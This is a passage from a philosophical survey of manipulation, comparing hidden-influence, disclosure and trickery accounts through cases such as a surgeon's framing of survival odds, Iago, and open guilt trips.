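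He concludes only that if mere substitution excuses ordinary nudges, it also excuses the spray. A defender of nudges can accept the spray, admit that some ordinary nudges wrong people, keep looking for a relevant difference between the two, or insist without argument that there is one. The cafeteria is a better test than the subway car in one respect, because the staff, unlike Jones, are trying to do people good. If they still wrong their customers, good intentions and a familiar kind of influence aren't enough to excuse them. But the argument won't persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with a mild and harmless vegetable spray.

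### Manipulation that people welcome

Buss's 2005 paper suggests another excuse, that people have no good reason to object to much of the manipulation they meet. She rejects the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Her first objection is that a manipulator doesn't usually take away the target's choice, and in fact relies on the target to make one. Her second is that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, since that would mean giving up things like courtship. She concludes that when we ought not to manipulate people, this has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

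Defenders of autonomy can answer that autonomy involves more than making a choice. A patient whose surgeon invents a telephone call from his children still makes up his own mind and keeps his own values. But if he mainly wants to do what his children would like, the lie makes him less able to do it, and that is plausibly a loss of autonomy. On courtship, they can say that the manipulations an autonomous person would agree to aren't the wrongful ones. Someone glad to have been courted with a little artifice would not have agreed to Johannes's plan for Cordelia.

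These answers don't undermine Buss's important point that calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether its target has a legitimate complaint. However, the lover is excused because the other person would welcome the artifice, which would be just as innocent if courtship were rare.

Cohen goes further than Buss, arguing that people depend on manipulation to get through awkwardness and misunderstanding, so it is "implausible to view manipulation as bad at its core". He thinks it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he adds that manipulation often promotes respect, through politeness and by protecting people's privacy. Suppose a host notices that a guest is close to tears and changes the subject before anyone can ask her about it. On Cohen's broad use of the word, the host may well have manipulated everyone at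 the table, and the guest will probably be grateful.

Noggle's complaint that this stretches the ordinary word applies here too. Another reply doesn't depend on the word. It draws on Marcia Baron's view that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel altogether. A footballer who sends a defender the wrong way, for example, does nothing even slightly wrong. In other situations the presumption remains, but other considerations may outweigh it. The host's tact could be one of the cancelled cases. Cohen might answer that a presumption with so many exceptions isn't worth much, and the number of exceptions depends partly on how often people manipulate each other harmlessly. But Cohen's examples excuse the host because of what the host's manipulation does for the guest, and a surgeon who wanted the same excuse would have to show something similar about her own manipulation.

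### A right that leaves ordinary influence alone

If deliberate non-rational influence can wrong people, we need a way to avoid condemning compliments and jokes. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that we have a right against interference with our minds, much like the right against interference with our bodies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects us against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Drugging someone without consent to change their mood is an obvious case. Douglas also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the prize boxes in computer games that make players want to keep playing.

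The clause about reasons exempts much ordinary influence. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, gives the example of making someone believe that it will rain. Doing this by stimulating her brain interferes with her mind, while telling her the forecast or pointing to the dark clouds only influences it.

The change must also be significant. Switching on a light sends photons into other people's eyes but hardly violates their bodies, and Douglas thinks trivial effects on the mind are similar. In a 2026 blog post, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, he suggests that the size of an interference may depend on how important the mental state is, for instance because many other mental states depend on it or the person identifies with it. This gives him an answer to the claim that non-rational influence is everywhere. A warm voice may affect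 every listener a little, but a right against significant interference doesn't forbid it.

People can also waive the right, as when a patient agrees in advance to be given a calming drug if he becomes delirious. Other considerations can outweigh the right, so infringing it isn't always wrong on balance. It also doesn't require us to always ask permission before affecting someone's mind. Douglas says he can compliment a stranger's outfit, or tell him off for littering, without wronging him.

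Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a right against all "nonrational" interventions on our thinking, a position that is much harder to defend against the objection that nonrational influence is everywhere. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses a distinction between direct interventions, which reach the brain without passing through the senses, and indirect ones, which people perceive.

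Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whom that article quotes, count a stimulus as indirect even if the person never consciously registers it. A right against only direct interventions would therefore allow all conversation, but it would also allow subliminal images, which Douglas's version does not.

His version leaves some cases unsettled. In 2024 Douglas said that deception, threats, rhetoric and framing effects fall in an "expansive grey area" where we can't tell by intuition whether they are interference. The surgeon's framing, "90% survive", is in that area. Her patient's response changes although his chances don't, which looks like insensitivity to reasons, but the change may be too small to count. The right also isn't meant as a theory of manipulation. A neuroscientist who secretly implants a true belief interferes with someone's mind, but on Noggle's 1996 account she may not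 manipulate them, because there is nothing wrong with the belief.

Sean Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* reports that Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object to even a limited right of this kind, arguing that more familiar rights make it unnecessary and that we have no general duty not to influence other people's minds. Aas defends the right, but in an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026) he grants that it isn't always wrong to bypass someone's reasoning. Where people have adequate defences, he thinks, doing so is part of life in a competitive society. He objects to high-pressure selling because it overwhelms those defences. On this view, everyday influence is acceptable because we can usually resist it, not because it is common.

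### Choosing the influence on purpose

If the crowd had thrown Jones against his rival, the rival would still have missed his interview, but he would have had no complaint against Jones. The subway reply depends on this difference between accident and deliberate action. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Douglas quotes, explain why it might carry over to choices. They say that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where accident would have influenced people just as strongly. Blumenthal-Barby compares this to slavery, which is terrible partly because someone else governs the slave, not only because he can't govern himself.

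It is less clear whether the wrong lies in the attempt or in its success. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* separates objections to nudging that apply as soon as someone tries to change people's behaviour from those that apply only if the behaviour changes. Jones both tries and succeeds, so we can't tell from his case which matters.

Jones also knows exactly what he is doing, unlike some people who profit from non-rational influence. A cafeteria manager might try to sell more salad by rearranging her shelves every week and keeping whichever layout sells the most. She doesn't know why one layout works better than another, and she has never decided to exploit anyone's habits or weaknesses. She is less like Jones than the surgeon is, though she isn't like the crowd either. A computer program that ran the same trials with nobody looking at the layouts would be even less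 like Jones, and we can't judge it from the subway story.

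## Hidden influence and the test of disclosure

A customer who reaches for the salad at eye level doesn't usually know that the cafeteria staff put it there to make her take it. Some philosophers think this ignorance is what makes an influence manipulative. They judge an influence by whether its target can recognize it, rather than by whether it is rational.

### What it takes for an influence to be hidden

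In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) compare ways a car dealership manager could get her sales team to work late in summer. She might argue that shoppers stay out later on long days, so the team would earn more commission by staying late. She might offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion in the paper's sense, because she openly gives the team something to consider and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. But people who give in to a threat still understand their situation and can say afterwards why they acted. If the manager lies about having the power to fire them, she manipulates them, because they no longer understand their situation.

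So persuasion and coercion are open, while manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter article by the same authors, requires both that the target isn't aware of the influence and that he couldn't easily become aware of it. The second condition stops the definition from covering every influence that people happen to overlook. A surgeon's encouraging smile, for example, isn't manipulative just because the patient is too nervous to notice it.

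The longer article joins the two parts with "or", so not noticing the influence is enough. The difference matters when the surgeon tells her patient that 90% of patients survive. He hasn't noticed that the wording affects him, but he can subtract 90 from 100, and if he wondered why she mentioned only survival, he might guess. If the two parts are joined with "and", she manipulates him only if that guess is hard to make.

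The influencer must also intend the influence to be hidden, which rules out accidental influences such as the weather. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in their target, and the authors think manipulation is more worrying the more closely it is tailored to one person. But strictly speaking, their definition requires only that the influence be intentionally hidden.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two stories about a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In the other, different friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Although she makes the better decision in the second story, Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulates her, because she knew what the first group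 was doing.

### Open appeals and degrees of awareness

This directly answers the ubiquity objection. All persuasion may contain non-rational influence, but that isn't what makes persuasion manipulative. A charity's photograph of a hungry child arouses pity, and anyone can see that the charity chose it for that purpose. Once we know that someone is trying to move us, we can decide how far to go along with the feeling. Cohen's argument about language fails for the same reason. Listeners rarely think about a speaker's tone of voice, but they can easily notice it. Some of his other examples, such as the inert whitener in the toothpaste, do count as manipulation under this test.

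Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what has to be visible. If a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people need only reliable assumptions. The average smoker can tell that health officials put the picture there to discourage smoking, and that it works partly by disgust. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same picture, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, smokers would be wrong about why it was there and could rightly feel manipulated.

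It is a good reply, but it makes the standard less demanding than the definition suggests. Jessica Nolan and colleagues (2008) hung messages on doors in California asking households to save energy. Telling people that most of their neighbours were already doing so reduced electricity use the most, yet people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving energy. They could read the message and see what it was for, but they misjudged its effect on them. If awareness requires knowing the effect, much ordinary persuasion is hidden, and the ubiquity objection applies again. If it only requires knowing roughly what the message is for, the surgeon may not count as manipulating her patient, since he knows that she is describing the risk to help him decide. To show that she is, defenders of the account would have to argue that he is wrong about why she chose those words.

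The account also helps answer the vagueness objection, because "easily" comes in degrees. In the series of surgeons, the patient can easily notice the third surgeon's smile, but would find it much harder to discover that the sixth chose her story about tennis because she knew the patient dreaded growing old. We can rank these influences by how hard they are to detect without finding the exact point where detection stops being easy.

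But the ranking doesn't follow the series to the end. The seventh and eighth surgeons add open pressure, which makes them no more manipulative than the sixth. The patient may well still think the eighth treated her worst of the three.

### Manipulators who hide nothing

Open pressure is a problem for the account. Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, while "making no secret of his intentions". Nagging and peer pressure are usually just as open. A teenager who nags for a phone needs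 his parents to notice, and friends who taunt someone for staying sober make it obvious what they want.

Susser and colleagues have two replies. In the longer article, they say that an open influence is either irresistible, in which case it is coercion, or resistible, in which case bad reasons have moved the target. In the shorter one, they suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried and failed to hide what they were doing.

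Neither reply deals with Adams's case. Wilson could have refused the drink, so Adams doesn't coerce her, but it seems wrong to say that he merely offers her a bad reason. He picks alcohol because he knows she will find it hard to refuse. He also never tries to hide anything, so this isn't a case of failed concealment.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, goes further and argues that the whole approach is mistaken. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision anyway. The hidden influence account assumes that people can weigh an influence once they have noticed it. Experiments would have to show how often they can, but Zaire's story is believable, and if she can't weigh the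 influence of the advertisements, knowing about it doesn't protect her. Klenk also cites Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate us without deceiving us. If manipulation were hidden by definition, Wood would have misunderstood the word.

Klenk's other main argument is that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on the target, since an influence that the target uncovers wouldn't be manipulation. He imagines a car salesman who asks a buyer to picture his colleagues' faces when they see him in the more expensive model. Whether the salesman manipulates the buyer would then depend on whether the buyer sees through him, perhaps by luck. Klenk thinks it should depend on the salesman instead. He adds that the definition encourages us to blame victims for not being more alert, and encourages governments to educate the public when they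 should be restraining the manipulators.

This argument is weaker than the examples. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", like deceiving. If you lie to me and I don't believe you, you haven't deceived me. Nobody concludes from this that I am to blame when I am deceived, or that we should fight fraud only by teaching people to be suspicious. When the salesman's attempt fails, Susser and colleagues can still say that he used a manipulative practice, meaning a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. But this defence works only when detection stops the influence. Janice sees what her father is doing and still cancels the trip, so his attempt succeeds by any ordinary standard and is not like a lie that nobody believed.

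Klenk concedes that requiring manipulation to be hidden solves a problem, which he calls the demarcation dilemma. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is unclear what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. Anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to distinguish manipulation from coercion and from influence that isn't wrong. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence.

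The account also counts some harmless acts as manipulation. A tactful host might change the subject before anyone can ask a tearful guest what is wrong. He hides his influence on purpose, and it works only if nobody notices it. The requirement of intention excludes a nurse who affects a patient unnoticed during an operation, because she isn't trying to hide, but it doesn't exclude the host. Susser and colleagues can say that the host manipulates his guests justifiably, as they say about some nudges. But they hold that even justified manipulation does some harm, and it is hard to say what harm the host has done.

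### Hiding the intention

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, offers one repair by arguing that a manipulator always deceives the target about what he intends. The target may know that someone is influencing her and be wrong only about why. On this view, a failed attempt still counts as manipulation. A salesman who pretends to be giving friendly advice has manipulated the buyer even if the buyer laughs at him, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. This avoids Klenk's problem about luck.

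In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2022) considers cases such as a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing to look like utility bills. He defines a manipulator as someone who tries to change what another person wants or does by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. Deniability is a useful addition because many guilt trips have it. A mother who says "Go and enjoy yourself, don't worry about us" can insist that she meant just that. Her son may be fairly sure what she is doing, but he can't easily accuse her of it.

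However, neither version covers Adams or Irving, who don't disguise their aims. In Rudinow's example, a wife announces that she is going to seduce her husband into staying at home. Bělohrad points out that she can be so explicit because she is certain he won't be able to resist. That explains her openness but not Irving's, since he has no such certainty about Tonya. Cognition and Culture's *Conviction, persuasion and manipulation* claims more generally that a manipulator by definition can't intend the audience to know about the manipulation. Sulking is a counterexample, because someone who sulks to get his way usually wants the other person to see that he is sulking and why.

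The repair also counts too much as manipulation. David hides his ulterior motive from Dina in both of Cohen's stories about the party, so a theory based on hidden intentions implies the same verdict on both, but Cohen's verdicts differ. A defender could dispute his judgement there, but would still have nothing to say about Adams. Hidden intentions explain more cases than hidden influence does, and why detection by luck makes no difference, but they don't explain open manipulation.

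### From secrecy to publicity

Transparency can also be used to test whether an influence is acceptable, rather than to define manipulation. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle bars a government from adopting any policy that it wouldn't be "able or willing to defend publicly to its own citizens". The philosopher Luc Bovens asks instead that any watchful person should in principle be able to unmask each nudge. A ministry that announced a campaign of subliminal messages against smoking would meet the first test by defending its policy in public, but it would fail the second because no viewer could detect a particular message.

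The political theorist T. M. Wilkinson objects that the publicity principle isn't precise enough, and that some governments seem comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. If the test is whether a government is willing to defend a policy publicly, the result depends on how shameless the government is. Asking whether it is able to defend the policy is better, but this requires a standard for what counts as a successful defence, and that standard would largely determine which policies pass.

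Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea try to supply one. They say that an influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Suitable Reasons*: the reasons the influencer offers for a claim or choice are ones that she herself regards as supporting it, even if she has other reasons against it.
- *Testimonial Honesty*: she intends to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information that bears on her intentions.

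Neither condition requires good reasoning. A woman might urge a friend to get vaccinated by telling him that none of her vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19. This is weak evidence, but if she believes it and thinks it is a reason to get vaccinated, she is persuading him rather than manipulating him.

An influencer can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a man sincerely argues that God doesn't exist, hoping that the conclusion will drive his listener to suicide. He is honest about God, but he violates Suitable Reasons because he doesn't regard atheism as a reason to die. A seller who calls junk food nutritious when he knows it has little nutritional value satisfies Suitable Reasons, since nutrition would be a suitable reason to buy the food, but he is dishonest.

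The two accounts can disagree about almost identical cases. British tax officials increased payments by writing to late payers, truthfully, that nine out of ten people pay on time. Dowding and Oprea think this letter could plausibly meet both conditions, if the officials regarded other people's compliance as a reason to pay. Susser and colleagues say a similar message in Minnesota was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden.

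Influencers often offer no visible reason. Staff who rearrange a cafeteria shelf say nothing to the customer, so they fail Testimonial Honesty, and Dowding and Oprea count the shelf as manipulation. A sign explaining the arrangement could fix this. Without one, we can use what they call the hypothetical disclosure test to judge how serious the manipulation is. We imagine what the influencer would say if she were fully honest, then ask how embarrassed she would be to say it and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The cafeteria could say, "We put healthy food at eye level because you are more likely to choose it there, and we want to encourage healthy eating." A supermarket that sells its best shelf space would have to say that it gave eye level to the highest bidder. That would be more awkward to say, and customers would probably like it less.

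Dowding and Oprea therefore answer the ubiquity objection by accepting that most real interactions may contain some manipulation, but they hold that much of it is too mild to matter. The vagueness objection also loses its force, since we can say that one influence is more manipulative than another without first dividing them into two groups.

### The surgeon and the guilt trip on the disclosure test

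The surgeon tells her patient that 90% survive, choosing those words for their effect. Whether she meets the first condition, Suitable Reasons, depends on which reason we assess. If it is the survival rate, she meets the condition, because she thinks a high survival rate is a good reason to operate. But Dowding and Oprea also count whatever actually moves people as a reason, even when they don't know it has moved them. The word "survive" may be moving her patient, and she surely doesn't think that hearing "survive" instead of "die" is a reason to have surgery.

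It makes no difference to the second. Her figure is true and relevant, but she hasn't said why she put it that way, which bears on her intentions, so she fails Testimonial Honesty.

The third step is to write the disclosure: "I said that 90% survive because patients agree more often when they hear it that way, and I think this operation is best for you." The surgeon might find this a little awkward to say. Some patients wouldn't mind, and others would be annoyed and want to think again about the 10% who die. The manipulation is real but fairly mild. If she is also paid for each operation and that influenced her choice of words, she has to mention that too, which makes the disclosure much harder to say. The last surgeon in the series would have to disclose that the children never telephoned.

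Irving's case depends almost entirely on the first step. He wants Tonya to feel guilty for preferring her plan. He regards her guilt as a suitable reason to give the plan up if he thinks she is being selfish and ought to feel guilty, but not if he has merely noticed that guilt works on her. He passes Testimonial Honesty in both cases because he hides neither his aim nor his method.

The disclosure would then be, "I've run out of arguments, so I'm trying to make you feel bad enough to give in." Tonya already knows this, but Irving may still be embarrassed to say it, and she may resent it. The test can therefore show that something is wrong with an entirely open influence, which the hidden influence account can't. But the cynical Irving fails because he uses a consideration he doesn't himself believe in, and that objection doesn't depend on whether he is open about it.

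The sincere Irving passes the test, which is harder to accept. Mike also passes, because he thinks it appropriate for Janice to feel extremely guilty, although Barnhill presents him as a clear manipulator. Dowding and Oprea judge influence by what the influencer believes, so a self-righteous bully can pass while a more self-aware one fails.

Embarrassment is also an unreliable measure. A shy person may blush at admitting that she wore perfume to a date, while a hardened swindler could describe his methods cheerfully. Asking the target partly corrects for this, but targets differ too, and a patient grateful to be alive may forgive the surgeon almost anything. Whether the target would accept the influence is also a separate question from whether it would still work after disclosure. The advertisements still work on Zaire although she rejects them, while the surgeon's wording might stop working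 on a patient who doesn't mind it.

### Disclosure as a means of manipulation

These tests treat disclosure as a remedy, but people can disclose information to influence others. The surgeon might say, "I'll be completely open with you about how doctors phrase these things," because she has learned that frank doctors get more signatures. Even if every word is true, the patient may become less wary when he should be asking about the risks.

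Philosophers of technology have had a similar debate about algorithmic transparency, which means showing people the factors that influence an algorithm's output. *Transparency as Manipulation* (2022) raised the worry that this transparency has a disciplinary power over the people it informs. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees that transparency can manipulate but thinks critics of transparency have misunderstood why. They rely on what he calls the vulnerability view, which ties manipulation to exploiting people's weaknesses. He prefers the indifference view, on which a manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the target any reasons she has.

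The difference shows up when a bank tells rejected applicants which factors counted against them. On the vulnerability view, the explanation is manipulative if it exploits some weakness in the applicants. On the indifference view, the bank manipulates them, even with accurate information, if it picks the version that produces the fewest complaints without caring whether it helps them understand the decision. This leaves open whether such manipulation is always objectionable. Ulrik Franke suggests that people can reasonably take different attitudes to it, and *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023) responds to that suggestion.

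The hypothetical disclosure test partly avoids this problem because nobody makes the disclosure, so nobody can use it to gain trust. But under a rule that requires real disclosures, people can use them that way. The surgeon's speech about openness would comply with such a rule unless the rule also required her to disclose her reason for giving the speech.

### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Hidden influence | Hidden intention | Dowding and Oprea's conditions |
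|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | Manipulation | Manipulation | Severe manipulation |
| Cigarette packet | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if the agency believes its own warning |
| Surgeon who says "90% survive" for its effect | Manipulation, unless the patient could easily spot it | Manipulation, if she passes the wording off as neutral | Mild manipulation |
| Irving's guilt trip | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if he doesn't think the guilt is a good reason |
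| Interview suit | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Very mild manipulation at most |

If Iago honestly stated his plans, he might not be embarrassed, but Othello would be appalled and the plot would fail. The health agency could print its disclosure on the packet: "This picture is here to frighten you, because smoking does this." The applicant in the suit strictly speaking fails Suitable Reasons if he thinks one day's clothes are no evidence of how well he would do the job, because he is then offering the interviewers a reason he doesn't believe in. But he could still tell them that he dressed up to make a good impression, which they would already have assumed.

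## Manipulation as trickery

Adams is trying to get Wilson to take a drink that she herself thinks she shouldn't have, though he doesn't lie to her or hide anything from her. Philosophers who defend a trickery account say that manipulators try to lead people astray, as Adams does here. The most familiar way to do this is deception, which gives the target a false belief. But a manipulator can also lead someone astray in what they want, feel or pay attention to.

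### Norms for beliefs, desires and emotions

In his 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle describes three cases he considers manipulation and asks what they have in common. Iago deceives Othello. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread, but doesn't deceive him. According to a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

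He answers that beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers, each with an ideal setting, and that a manipulator tries to move at least one of them further from that setting.

- *Beliefs* should be true, and we should attend to those that are relevant. A liar tries to make someone violate the first norm. Someone who raises red herrings, or buries the important facts under trivial ones, tries to make them violate the second, even if everything he says is true.
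- *Desires* should match our beliefs about what we have most reason to do. Skinner's students gave him a desire to move towards the door without giving him any reason to go there. A tempter tries to make someone want the worse option more than the one she thinks is better.
- *Emotions* should suit the situation. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter may reasonably feel sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her.

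Emotions also direct attention, and they should direct it to what matters. Suppose Jill fears losing her job. Jack reminds her of the layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Her fear may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to that decision.

This explains why Adams is a manipulator even though he is open about it. Wilson believes she has most reason to stay sober, and Adams is trying to make her want a drink more. Contrary to Susser and colleagues, Noggle's account also implies that friends who openly parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink manipulate her, because they are tempting her.

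### Mills's and Barnhill's versions

Claudia Mills gave a similar account in 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound. On her account, the manipulator cares only whether a reason influences the other person, not whether it justifies anything.

Mills's version fits Iago and dishonest advertisers, but Noggle objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Skinner's students, for example, gave him no reasons, good or bad. Requiring disguise also excludes people like Adams, who don't pretend that their reasons are good.

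Barnhill's 2014 definition is closer to Noggle's. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that the person "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion" in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest, or likely not in the present context. The word "directly" excludes cases where the influencer changes only the target's options. Unlike Noggle, Barnhill doesn't require the influencer to be trying to cause the fault.

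Influencing someone for her own good can still meet the condition about self-interest. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner, and Irving lies to her to stop her going back. The lie may well be in her interest, but false beliefs about one's partner typically aren't in one's interest, so Irving can still count as a manipulator. The condition is more likely to exclude someone like a coach who makes a nervous player slightly overconfident. If slight overconfidence typically helps players, the coach manipulates her on Noggle's definition but not on Barnhill's.

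### Whose standard counts?

Reasonable people disagree about whether a slight deserves anger or only annoyance, and Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for this. So he uses the influencer's own standard. On his view, you manipulate someone if you try to move her away from what you think is ideal for her, even if you are wrong about what is ideal. Mills also uses the influencer's standard. Jason Hanna prefers an objective one, based on whether the belief, emotion or reason really is faulty.

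The two standards give different results for a racist who stirs up fear of a minority that he sincerely believes is dangerous. He manipulates his listeners by the objective standard, because the fear is unwarranted, but not by Noggle's, because he is trying to make them as afraid as he thinks they should be. Noggle accepts this result. He says we can criticize the man for his racism instead, and that the man may be even worse than someone who only pretends to be a racist to manipulate people.

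They can also disagree the other way round. Suppose Desdemona had been unfaithful and Iago didn't know it. Othello's belief would be true and his jealousy would fit the facts, but Iago would still be trying to mislead him. Noggle can easily say that Iago manipulates him. Someone who prefers the objective standard would have to find a fault elsewhere, perhaps in Othello's reliance on a planted handkerchief.

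Noggle gives two arguments for judging manipulation by the influencer's own standards. The first is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. The second is that people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and they know their own standards better than anyone else's.

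These are good arguments about how to judge the influencer, but the racist's listeners end up with an unwarranted fear whether or not he is sincere. Barnhill thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Perhaps that is because we sometimes use it to criticize what someone did and sometimes to describe what happened to the target. Noggle deliberately starts with what the influencer does, but people who want to protect the public will probably care more about what happens to the target.

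Without some further condition, an objective standard would count a doctor who honestly passed on a wrong statistic as a manipulator. Hanna's formulation excludes the doctor because it requires the intentional use of non-rational means. Noggle's standard, by contrast, is too lenient toward self-righteous people. A child who sulks because he sincerely believes that his wishes matter most is not acting manipulatively on this account. Janice's father Mike isn't either, and he passes Dowding and Oprea's test for the same reason.

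### Emotional influence that induces no fault

The trickery account answers the ubiquity objection by denying its first premise, that manipulation differs from persuasion by using non-rational influence. Suppose a friend describes starving children in vivid detail because she thinks you aren't giving their suffering enough weight. She is appealing to your emotions, but she is trying to make them fit the facts better. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". He applies the same term to a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient already thinks best.

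The same technique can therefore be manipulation in one case and not in another, depending on the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. The picture of the diseased lung is not manipulative if smokers ought to be as afraid as the agency is trying to make them, but if the agency used a similar picture to make people panic about a harmless food additive, it would be manipulating them. This also explains why nobody has managed to list the manipulative techniques.

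A sceptic might restate the objection as the claim that every attempt to persuade also tries to induce some small fault. Some of Cohen's examples from an ordinary morning fit this description. A smile bigger than you feel is meant to give your landlord a false belief, and the toothpaste manufacturer hopes you will believe that an inert whitener makes your teeth white. But a tone of voice often just helps the listener understand, and the surgeon with the printed sheet isn't trying to make her patient think, feel or want anything he shouldn't. So attempts to induce a fault are common, but they aren't in everything we say, as non-rational influence is.

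### Why the boundary is blurred

On this account, we should expect to be unsure whether something is manipulation when we are unsure what is fitting or relevant. This is roughly what happens in the series of surgeons. If the sixth surgeon's patient wants the operation so that he can stay active, her story about tennis seems relevant. If the story has little to do with the operation he needs, she is using his fear of growing old to distract him. The seventh surgeon tells the patient that his children would want him to go ahead. People disagree about how much weight a patient should give to his children's wishes, but nobody doubts that an invented telephone call is a bad reason.

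The account therefore predicts which cases will be doubtful and explains what the doubt is about, in addition to holding that a blurred boundary can be real.

This explanation works best with the objective standard. On Noggle's own standard, the sixth surgeon isn't manipulating her patient if she is sure that the story is relevant, even if the rest of us disagree. We may still find it hard to classify her, but only because we can't read her mind. Noggle says that to know whether Smith acts manipulatively in making Jones angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. That makes manipulation hard to detect, but it doesn't make a case borderline, because a borderline case stays doubtful even when we know all the facts. On Noggle's standard, such cases arise only when the influencer has no definite view,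 for instance if the surgeon has never decided how much old age ought to matter to her patient.

### The Mistake Account

Trickery doesn't seem to cover all manipulation. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone needn't mislead them about anything. Noggle, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that this kind of pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. Philosophers also call this weakness of will. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The argument for including pressure runs like this:

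1. Having a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, is a mistake.
2. Manipulative trickery works by getting the target to adopt a faulty mental state.
3. Acting against your own better judgement is also a mistake, even if all your beliefs are true.
4. Manipulative pressure works when, and because, the target acts against her better judgement.
5. So trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake.

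A mother might be convinced that her son is too young for a phone. After he nags her for a week, she buys him one. She still thinks he is too young, but giving in gets her quiet now, while the benefits of refusing are months away. Noggle thinks manipulators often exploit this tendency to choose a smaller immediate good over a greater later one. Michael Cholbi similarly suggests that manipulation can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

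In the fourth and crucial step, Noggle claims that manipulative pressure in general is an attempt to make desires depart from judgement. The third step was already part of the 1996 account, which treated temptation this way. If the new claim is true, trickery and pressure are not two irreducibly different kinds of manipulation.

### Where is the surgeon's mistake?

A surgeon can tell a patient that "90% survive" or that "10% die." The figures are the same, so neither wording gives him a false belief about his chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the surgeon manipulates him by her choice of wording, but doesn't settle the question. If she does, and manipulation is trickery, his mistake must be something other than a false belief about his chances.

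The mistake might be in the patient's attention or his emotions. Hearing only about survival may lead him to think too little about dying, or make him less afraid than a 10% risk of death warrants. But if he was already far too frightened, hearing the figure put this way might make him more realistic. We can't tell from the sentence alone which has happened.

Suppose this patient would agree to the operation after hearing "90% survive" and refuse it after hearing "10% die". The odds are the same, so unless the choice is so close that either answer is reasonable, one of his answers would be a mistake, though we can't tell which from this alone. If the operation is best for him, refusing would be the mistake, and the surgeon's wording prevents it.

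However, he could still be making a mistake in how he decides. He may have reached the right answer because of a word that has no bearing on whether the operation is a good idea. If that counts as a mistake in his mental processes, the surgeon induces it even when her advice is excellent. But "10% die" could induce the same kind of mistake in the other direction, so she may again have no neutral option. Her best response is to give both figures and explain that they mean the same thing. That may not completely remove the effect of wording, but she would at least be trying to reduce it.

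On the influencer's standard, she is offering non-rational counsel if she thinks her patient is too frightened and wants to calm him down to a sensible level, but she is manipulating him if she thinks he ought to worry about the risk and wants him to overlook it until he has signed. Noggle allows that it may sometimes be right to put someone in a worse state of mind temporarily to get him to a better one, though he would still call it manipulation.

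### Objections to the appeal to mistakes

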